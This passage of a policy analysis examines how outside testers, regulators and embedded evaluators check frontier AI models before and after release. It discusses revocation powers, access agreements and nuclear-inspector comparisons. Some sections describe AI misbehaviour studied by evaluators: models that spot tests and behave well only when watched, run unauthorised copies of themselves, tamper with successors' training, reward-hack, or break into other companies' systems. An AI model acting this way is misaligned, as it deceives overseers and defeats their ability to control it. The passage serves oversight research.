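The order was not a conditional approval, because nobody had told Anthropic in advance what result would lead to withdrawal, how it could respond, or what it would have to do to restore access. The order also cut off users by nationality, which has little to do with whether a jailbreak works. A condition written beforehand could have required Anthropic to block the technique within three days and to restrict only the hacking-related functions until it did.

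An unpredictable power to withdraw models may also discourage early release. A developer that fears losing its customers without warning could wait for more evidence, which might be good for safety, or release only in countries with clearer rules. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, all new frontier releases would essentially stop, since every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses.

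### Who should be able to revoke an approval

A developer can act fastest because it controls the servers and sees the misuse alerts first. But it also loses the most money by acting, so an outside authority needs its own power to withdraw a model. In the EU, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

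The Commission doesn't approve models before release, so it can't attach conditions to an approval. But if a developer offers measures during talks about a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding. This could work like a conditional approval if the measures included a study with a deadline, though it would start only after officials had become worried.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger power for the US government. The largest models would undergo mandatory outside testing for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could "block or deter" its release, or reverse a release that had already happened. Amodei compared this to US aircraft regulation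 and wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The June order shows why that protection matters. Officials had relied on export controls, and Anthropic objected to the process while repeating that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a clear law. Those two positions are consistent, but a law that satisfied Anthropic might slow withdrawal. If officials had to hold a hearing before every suspension, a dangerous model could stay online for months.

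One solution is to separate emergency suspension from final withdrawal. A named official could suspend a model immediately for up to 14 days, giving the developer written reasons. Access would resume unless a panel of technical experts then confirmed the suspension. The developer could appeal to someone who hadn't taken part in the decision, as drug companies can. If a model had 50 million users and the hearing took two weeks, suspending the model before the hearing would avoid 100 million user-weeks of exposure. If the alarm were false, users would go without the model for two weeks.

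The official should also have milder options, such as closing the model to new customers, switching off one of its tools, or limiting it to vetted users. An official who can only take the whole model offline may wait until the evidence is overwhelming, or do far more damage than the problem justifies.

### Customers who come to depend on the model

The longer people use a model, the harder it becomes to withdraw. A software company may build its product around the model, and a hospital may use it to find weaknesses in its network. After ten weeks, customers will have changed how they work and perhaps stopped paying for alternatives. They will object to a withdrawal, and reviewers may demand stronger evidence of danger than they would have needed to refuse the release.

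Anthropic's other models stayed online in June, so its customers could fall back on them. A conditional approval could require the developer to keep the previous model running until the conditions had been met, and to warn customers that the new one might be withdrawn at short notice. Customers doing important work would test their systems with both models. If the new model were then withdrawn, they would lose its improvements over the previous one but still have a working service.

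Running the old model alongside the new one is expensive, particularly when computing power is scarce, and switching back can cause errors because a program written for the new model may need abilities the old one lacks. Some customers would probably wait until the approval became permanent, which would reduce both the benefit of early release and the exposure to the new model's risks.

Covis wanted patients to be able to finish their courses of Makena, and customers of a withdrawn AI model would want to finish their projects. A developer could let them keep using the model if the danger comes from a particular kind of misuse and the developer knows the customers well. This wouldn't be safe if the model itself might act against its users.

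### Models with published weights

A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. The FDA had a small version of this problem with Makena, because distributors and clinics still had supplies of the drug when its approval ended. Those supplies would eventually run out or expire, but weights don't expire, and anyone who has a copy can make more.

Conditional approval therefore makes no sense for published weights, even with a short deadline. The argument for postponing the human study also fails, because it assumes that strong safeguards will protect the public in the meantime. Someone with the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers and monitoring, and can train away its refusals.

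The developer could instead offer the model through its own service during the conditional period and publish the weights only after the last study. In the example, users of the service would get the model after nine weeks, while people who wanted the weights would have to wait at least until the study's results arrived in week 11 and reviewers had judged what the model could do without its safeguards. The wait would frustrate researchers who need to examine the weights and companies that can't send confidential data to an outside service. But if the study found a serious danger, the developer would still have the only copy.

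## Access agreements and cleared staff arranged in advance

A developer can shorten the release delay by preparing for outside testing while the model is still in training. Unlike conditional approval, this doesn't leave a study until after release. In the invented schedule, setting up access for outside testers takes the first two weeks after training. Finishing that work earlier cuts the time from training to release from eleven weeks to nine, and the testers still run the same tests on the same model.

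### What has to be ready before the first test

Government testers need the most preparation, because they may use classified tests and want a version of the model without its safeguards.

| Task | What it involves | Can people finish it before training ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and confidentiality terms | Who may see the model and the results, and who may publish them | Yes |
| Liability | Who pays if a tester leaks the model or a test damages someone else's computers | Yes |
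| Security clearances | Background checks on everyone who will handle classified material | Yes, if they apply many months ahead |
| Secure rooms and computers | Space and hardware approved for classified work | Yes, if they know roughly how much computing the model needs |
| Access with safeguards off | A version that doesn't refuse, and accounts that bypass the classifiers | Only the procedure, since the final version doesn't exist yet |
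| Test software | Programs that give the model tasks and tools and record what it does, adapted to the developer's systems | Mostly, by rehearsing on an older model |

By August 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. A government tester who gives a model hacking tools will therefore want to know who is liable if the model gets out.

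Security clearances take the longest to arrange. The news site ClearanceJobs reports that an employee of an American defence contractor waits 243 days on average for a first Top Secret clearance. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97, and the decision 126. A Secret clearance, one level below, takes 197 days. An AI company's engineers would probably face similar waits.

Official figures can make vetting look much faster than it is. The *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a progress report from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports the fastest investigations in over a decade, with an average of 57 days for Top Secret. That average covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. The full process took 205 days across the whole government, according to Jones's guide for recruiters, *DCSA Processing Times*.

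If a clearance takes 243 days, a company that releases a major model every two months would have to apply about four models ahead. Developers are unlikely to hold a release that long for one engineer's clearance. The testers would more likely go ahead without that engineer or drop the classified part of the work, so a missing clearance probably reduces assurance more than it delays release.

A company also needs its own clearance before it can keep classified material on its premises. DCSA, the Defense Department agency that handles these checks, aims to complete 90% of them within 14 days of receiving the paperwork and the rest within 30.

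The time needed to negotiate contract terms is harder to estimate. NIST, which houses CAISI, announced its agreements with developers without mentioning how long they took to negotiate. The White House took about two months to design its voluntary testing framework. According to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026), it planned to discuss the tests with companies only after that. The two months are at best a rough guide, because officials were designing the tests as well as the terms.

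### What CAISSI's agreements cover

A standing access agreement sets out how an outside tester will get access to a developer's future models. CAISI signed its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart, AISI.

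Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI also acts as the industry's main contact in government, which should spare developers from negotiating with every agency.

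Neither announcement mentions a minimum testing period, a deadline for handing over the model or how accidents will be handled. If the agreements leave those points open, lawyers and engineers have to settle them again for each model. A fuller agreement might require the developer to give ten working days' notice, provide the final model and a version without refusals on the same day, and allow three weeks of testing. It could also give testers the previous model to practise on, so that they can find problems, such as software that can't read the developer's logs, while the new model is still being trained.

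By May 2026, CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, or about two a month since the first agreements. This rate doesn't show how long each evaluation took, because testers may have worked on several at once and NIST didn't break down the total by date or model. The week CAISSI had with Claude Opus 4.5 is one of the few public figures for a single model. Without durations from before and after the agreements, outsiders can't tell how much time the agreements have saved.

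An agreement on testing also doesn't settle who decides on the release. OpenAI's agreement was almost two years old when the government asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Sam Altman writing that the company had planned an open launch. CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions to delay and then approve the model, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Preparing for one agency saves a developer little time if other officials then hold up the release.

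### The 30-day window

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a second route to government access. For models above the order's classified threshold, it provides a window of up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer can choose together with officials.

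This access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that people with legitimate access will steal or misuse it. An evaluator might have a version of the model that helps with any attack, and might also learn a launch date or test score that an investor would pay for. Sensible rules would limit who can use the model, log every session and forbid evaluators from trading in the developer's shares.

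The order names the legal and confidentiality protections but doesn't define them. In June, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine listed them among the questions the government still had to answer. The finished framework may answer those questions, but the White House has kept it secret.

The timing is also unclear. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension, or what happens when they run out. De Mooy proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. A fixed maximum could help a developer more than a shorter window with no firm end, because the developer could plan a launch around a known date.

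An earlier draft of the order that President Trump signed allowed a much longer window of 90 days. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, this was the only substantive difference between the two versions. Ninety days is almost 13 weeks, which is longer than the whole hypothetical schedule.

A 30-day window for government access needn't delay general release. In the invented schedule, if the government gets the model at the start of week 4, when capability tests begin, the window ends two days into week 8, while testers are attacking the safeguards. A limited release planned for the end of week 7 would slip by two days, because the window has to end before trusted partners get access.

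The window matters more to a developer that has shortened every other step. If access is arranged in advance and the developer also uses checkpoint testing, rolling review and agreed tests, the model could come out four weeks after training. A full 30-day window starting when training ended would then be the longest step. The developer could start the window earlier by giving the government a late checkpoint, followed by a bridging test on the final model. The order doesn't specify which version the government should receive.

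### When Washington wanted to test first

Developers can let several governments test a model at the same time. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the original Politico report, which traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

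Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released on 22 September.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction and that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of the story. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't responded to Reuters when the account was published.

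When testers work at the same time instead of in sequence, reviewers wait only for the slowest of them. If the US tests take four weeks, AISI's take three, and reviewers need both sets of results, they wait four weeks instead of seven.

| Schedule | Governments test at the same time | AISI waits for the US |
|---|---|---|
| Access set up after training | 11 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Access ready when training ends | 9 weeks | 10 weeks |
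| Access ready, plus checkpoint testing, rolling review and agreed tests | 5 weeks | 8 weeks |

In the first two rows, the sequence adds only a week because AISI does most of its work while others test the safeguards. In the third row, AISI's work has much less to overlap with, so the sequence adds three weeks, which is more than the two weeks the access agreements saved.

A developer with a fixed launch date might instead cut the second tester's time or leave that tester out. That would be a loss, because AISI appears to find things that others miss. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's June models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none by CAISSI. The comparison is a little unfair to CAISSI, which may have reported findings that the companies couldn't publish.

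Giving a country's defenders a head start on a model that is very good at hacking makes some sense. But AISI also tests for other dangers, such as models that deceive their users, and delaying those tests doesn't make American networks more secure. The two governments could start testing at the same time and agree that neither will use the model outside the test until the US has finished its repairs.

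### Agreements that either side can abandon

The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. The government has since renegotiated both to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The 2024 announcement promised close work with AISI, but the May 2026 announcement doesn't mention it. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements without explaining why, according to Transformer.

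The officials behind the agreements also change. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In November, the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, was due to take over the Office of the National Cyber Director temporarily (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 2026). A new official may not know about an informal promise to reply within a week, or feel bound by it.

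A binding contract or a law would help. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISSI's role into statute, making it harder for an administration to abolish the centre. Developers would still need a reason to cooperate, which at the moment may be fear of what happens if they refuse. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order taking Anthropic's models offline in June left the framework voluntary in name only. If so, access may be more reliable than the memoranda suggest, but it depends on the government's goodwill towards each company.

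### A small staff becomes a queue

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Transformer also counts half of a two-year government loan, which brings CAISI's funding this year to $15 million and puts AISI's at almost six times that amount. AISI also has more than three times the staff.

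An agreement gives a developer the right to a test, but a testing team may not be available when the model is ready. Suppose the five companies with agreements each release a model every two months, and each model takes a team three weeks to test. The 30 models a year would require 90 weeks of work. Two teams could do this, but they would be busy 87% of the time, so new models would often have to wait. A three-week wait would be longer than the two weeks saved on access.

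Developers also tend to release models at around the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on the same day in September, so both would have wanted testers in the same weeks. CAISSI can't quickly hire more people to shorten a queue for classified work, because new staff may need more than six months to get clearances. It could ask developers for their release plans and book testers in advance, or borrow cleared experts from other agencies. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use as assessors could serve as a reserve.

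### Secrecy, familiarity and the White House

Outsiders can't check most of this work. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISSI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISSI still wasn't publishing its research in November. Classified tests have to stay secret, but the government can generally disclose how many models were tested, how long each took and the outcome. De Mooy wants it to publish these figures every year, which would also show whether standing agreements make testing faster.

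Testers can grow too close to a company, much as reviewers in a rolling review can become committed to a project. Secrecy makes this harder to notice. The same few people may test a company's models for years and depend on its engineers for help. Under a voluntary agreement, they may also worry that a harsh report will make the company less willing to share its next model. Rotating testers between companies would reduce the problem but is difficult with so few testers.

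Political pressure is a separate concern. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

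Neither side has much evidence yet. The report doesn't describe the White House changing any finding, and CAISSI's tests seem to have had little influence on the June decisions about Anthropic's models, so better access to decision-makers could be useful. But an informal arrangement leaves few records. If CAISSI sent its written findings to the developer and the White House at the same time, officials would find it harder to soften them unnoticed.

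### Whether the saving costs any assurance

Arranging access early changes neither the model nor the tests, so it doesn't directly make testers more likely to miss a danger. It does raise that risk slightly in an indirect way, because a quicker release gives the developer's own staff less time with the model. If staff complete 5,000 sessions a week and a serious failure happens once in 10,000 sessions, the chance that it never appears before release is about 0.4% over eleven weeks and 1.1% over nine. The developer could make up for this by giving the model to more staff.

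The other drawbacks come from how governments manage the arrangement, and most would exist without it. A small agency has a queue with or without signed agreements, and officials can pressure even testers who negotiated access only last week. The exception is familiarity between testers and developers, because a standing agreement is meant to bring the same testers back for each model.

Preparing early can also improve assurance. Many outside testers have had about a week with a model before a fixed launch date, so time spent setting up accounts and software leaves less time for testing. If set-up takes two of seven days, completing it beforehand gives them 40% more testing time without delaying release.

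## Outside evaluators working inside the developer

Even with an access agreement, outside testers often see a model only shortly before release. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer while models are being trained or used only by staff. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model's development, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to staff.

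People who argue for embedding evaluators mainly want them to have better access, and any time saved is a by-product. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

### How embedding could save time

Evaluators who have worked inside a company for months already have accounts and working test software, and they know how the company trains and monitors its models. In the invented schedule, this would remove the two weeks of setting up access and probably the week of agreeing on the tests, so release would come after eight weeks instead of eleven. But a standing access agreement and tests agreed in advance save the same three weeks, so a developer that already had both would save no more time by having evaluators inside.

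Embedded evaluators can explain a strange test result faster than visiting testers can. A visiting tester has to request training records, wait for somebody to find and approve them, and often ask for more. An embedded evaluator can look up the records and ask the engineer who designed the training task. Suppose one release in three produces a strange result, and explaining it takes a visitor ten working days and an embedded evaluator three. Embedding would then save an average of a little over two working days per release.

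Embedded evaluators may also find a fault while it is still easy to fix. If they notice during training that a task rewards cheating, engineers can replace the task. If testers find the resulting behaviour only in the final model, the developer may have to train the model further and repeat six weeks of capability and safeguard tests.

These savings bring a release forward only if it would otherwise wait for the evaluators. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 partway through that period. METR was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so the release didn't depend on its findings.

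Developers could save time before release by reusing embedded evaluators' earlier findings. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants outside assessors to examine its safety cases for training, internal use and release, and to check that staff kept to the conditions in them. An assessor who had already checked the case for internal use could concentrate on what had changed since.

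### Apollo Research's case against testing only the final checkpoint

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, argues that evaluators need the same access as employees. Under the usual arrangement, Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them.

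Apollo's first premise is that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, often long before release. A misaligned model might run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo adds that a final test couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

One objection is that developers can run early tests themselves, as OpenAI now does before staff use a model. Apollo Research accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could learn, but replies that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models. It adds that a specialist group can spread the cost of those skills over several developers, though this requires several developers to let the group in. The Frontier Model Forum also values outsiders' independence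 and specialist knowledge, but as a complement to internal safety work.

The second premise is that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, they may depend on whether monitoring covers every place where staff use the model, and on how the company responds to worrying behaviour. This is the most convincing part of the argument, because testing a model can't reveal either of these things. An auditor could also inspect procedures on occasional visits, so the premise doesn't show that evaluators need to work inside the company permanently. But a company can prepare for a visit, and a procedure that works during an audit may lapse when a launch approaches.

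Finally, Apollo points to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026) had explained in May that a deceptive model with this ability could seem harmless in tests and behave differently afterwards. Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models in Apollo's tests, but it also mentioned being tested much more often, and once greeted the evaluators in its written reasoning. Apollo was therefore less confident that the model had really improved.

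Embedded evaluators can study records of a model's real work, during which it has less reason to suspect a test. This may not solve the problem, because a model could behave well at work if it knows the company is watching. Still, *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also states that outside evaluators lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

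Together, the premises make a good case that testing only the final checkpoint isn't enough. The case for using outsiders also depends on trust, because a developer benefits from reassuring results and can't publish all its evidence. An independent group can examine confidential material and publish only its conclusion. Apollo had an interest too, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument.

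### METR, SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team had six members and used the company's equipment and offices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's first report from inside the company took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

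METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Both estimates are very uncertain, but METR could hardly have made them by testing a finished model for a few days, because they require knowledge of how the company works.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could redact non-public information but had no veto over METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and included a table of the important evidence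 it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the redacted evidence.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Together, that would average at least $400 million a year, or 40 times what the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre receives.

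### OpenAI's pilot with four organisations

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. If all six work full time, this comes to about 100 person-weeks, compared with the three days Apollo spent on GPT-6 Astra.

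Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project. From early December, Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. They take no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

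Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the plans for the other two organisations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help monitor and debug training.

| Evaluator | Task | Publication and main limits |
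|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | How much AI speeds up the company's research | Publishes its conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | How well the company's alignment tests work | One report, with no results on models that only staff use |
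| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Publishes some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. Transluce will study at least one such model, and Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise in these models. The public may therefore learn least about the models that most need outside scrutiny. OpenAI's board safety committee will get Transluce's full findings, so someone outside management will at least see them.

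### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation.

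Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and considers the four organisations good choices, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. OpenAI has also drawn up protocols for conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution.

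Another of OpenAI's rules bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell the evaluators unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents evaluators from publishing office rumours as fact, but an employee's account of a suppressed warning may be hard to establish without OpenAI's confirmation.

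The critics are right about the promise, but how much the restrictions matter depends on the task. Transluce can learn a lot about alignment tests from the tests and their transcripts, without reading Slack messages. Apollo wants to know whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use, so it would benefit from hearing from employees who noticed something odd and never reported it.

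### Keeping embedded evaluators independent

On 18 September, more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls on developers to

- rely on independent evaluators who keep editorial control
- embed several organisations with different kinds of expertise
- let evaluators publish their findings and speak directly to the board
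- protect evaluators from retaliation
- give them the access of highly privileged employees.

Evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture may have difficulty meeting the first condition because it helps businesses and governments adopt AI and could profit from good relations with the companies that make it. That work also gives it useful knowledge of how customers use models. Goodfire's independence is also open to question because The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though it also reported that Goodfire refused.

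Protection for evaluators doesn't help much if employees are afraid to talk to them. In a Fortune opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that recent firings at OpenAI exposed the danger of relying on companies to supervise themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so the view isn't neutral. But an employee who fears dismissal has reason to keep quiet, particularly if the company has to know about the conversation.

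Evaluators also need to keep some test questions hidden from developers, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out. This is harder for an evaluator who works in the developer's building and on its computers. Embedded evaluators could study records on the company's systems and run their secret tests elsewhere, if the developer gives them access to the model from outside.

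Evaluators need skill as well as access. EconoTimes reports a comment by Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Even with full access for six weeks, a less experienced team may miss a problem that an experienced tester would recognise in a day.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House has asked companies for a looser commitment. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December after meeting the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

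By 31 December 2026, each company is supposed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

Hiring an auditor involves much less than embedding one. A company could meet the December date by contracting a firm that reads its documents twice a year, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The dates are still somewhat useful because companies that have never had an outside auditor will have to settle contracts and confidentiality terms, which could save time later if the auditor took part in release decisions.

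### Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants

The nuclear industry has a much older example of outsiders working inside the companies they check. Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants, usually at least two at each site. These resident inspectors tour the plant, watch the control room, read maintenance records and check that the operator follows its licence. The operator must give them an office and the same access as regular employees, and must make sure that nobody announces an inspector's arrival.

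Several rules protect the inspectors' independence:

- The NRC chooses and pays them. Nuclear companies fund most of its budget, but through compulsory fees, so an operator can't punish an inspector by withholding money.
- Inspectors can't own shares in the nuclear companies that the NRC regulates.
- The NRC has normally moved them to another site after at most seven years, to prevent them from becoming too close to the staff.
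- Federal law forbids operators from retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns.

Embedded evaluators at AI companies have weaker versions of these protections. METR and Transluce stay financially independent of developers by refusing payment, but as nonprofits they have to raise funds elsewhere. OpenAI can reject individual members of Transluce's team. It says it will screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but a company could also use that power to keep out a persistent critic. Most importantly, an AI company can decline to renew the arrangement, whereas a nuclear operator can't dismiss its inspectors.

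Inspectors also have much more time to learn the systems they check. A reactor changes slowly, so what an inspector learns in the first year is still useful in the fifth. At OpenAI's 2026 pace, Apollo's four months would span about two major releases. A team of embedded evaluators would gain more from staying for a year or two, with some members rotating out, than from a series of short pilots.

### Presence without the power to delay a release

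Resident inspectors normally can't close a plant on their own authority, but they report to the NRC, which can order a shutdown or suspend a licence. The published terms at Anthropic and OpenAI don't describe evaluators having a similar power over a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

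The earlier example, in which the developer acts on only three out of four warnings, gives a rough idea of how much the missing power to delay releases matters. Suppose embedded evaluators raise the share of dangers found from 80% to 90%, or a power to delay releases raises the share of warnings the developer acts on from 75% to 95%. The table gives the chance of releasing a dangerous model, again starting from a 10% chance that the model is dangerous.

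| | Developer acts on 75% of warnings | Developer acts on 95% of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Tests find 80% of dangers | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Tests find 90% of dangers | 3.3% | 1.5% |

With these numbers, the evaluators' presence alone adds some assurance, but less than the power to delay would. If the developer ignored every additional warning they gave, their presence would add no assurance, and the risk would stay at 4%.

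Evaluators without formal power can still influence a company by publishing. METR's report on Anthropic led some people to call for new regulation, according to NPR. But a report published after a release can only affect later models or lead the developer to withdraw the current one. Going to the board is faster. Transluce can take concerns directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has formally asked for delays.

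Rules agreed in advance could give evaluators more influence without letting them decide on a release. A nuclear plant's licence lists conditions under which the operator must shut down the reactor, such as a vital safety system staying broken beyond a set time, and inspectors check that the operator complies. A developer could similarly promise not to release a model until embedded evaluators had confirmed that its monitoring covered all internal use and that no serious alert remained unexplained.

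Even a regulator with full legal power may hesitate to use it. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection, but the agency then let it run until February. Workers later found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the damage grew. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely to reduce the cost to the operator.

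A power to delay would also slow releases considerably if evaluators used it too readily. One compromise is a single pause of up to ten working days, after which the board would have to decide and give the evaluators its reasons in writing. If they paused one release in ten for the full ten days over a concern that turned out to be harmless, the average delay would be one working day per release. That is about half the time they would save, in the earlier example, by explaining strange results faster.

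## Whether faster testing shortens release, and whether it should

Embedded evaluators, like the other designs, can bring a release forward only if the developer would otherwise have waited for testing. That is one of four premises behind the case for faster testing:

1. Testing is what holds up a release.
2. The time saved isn't lost again elsewhere.
3. Most of the assurance survives.
4. An earlier release is worth having.

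### The designs combined on one schedule

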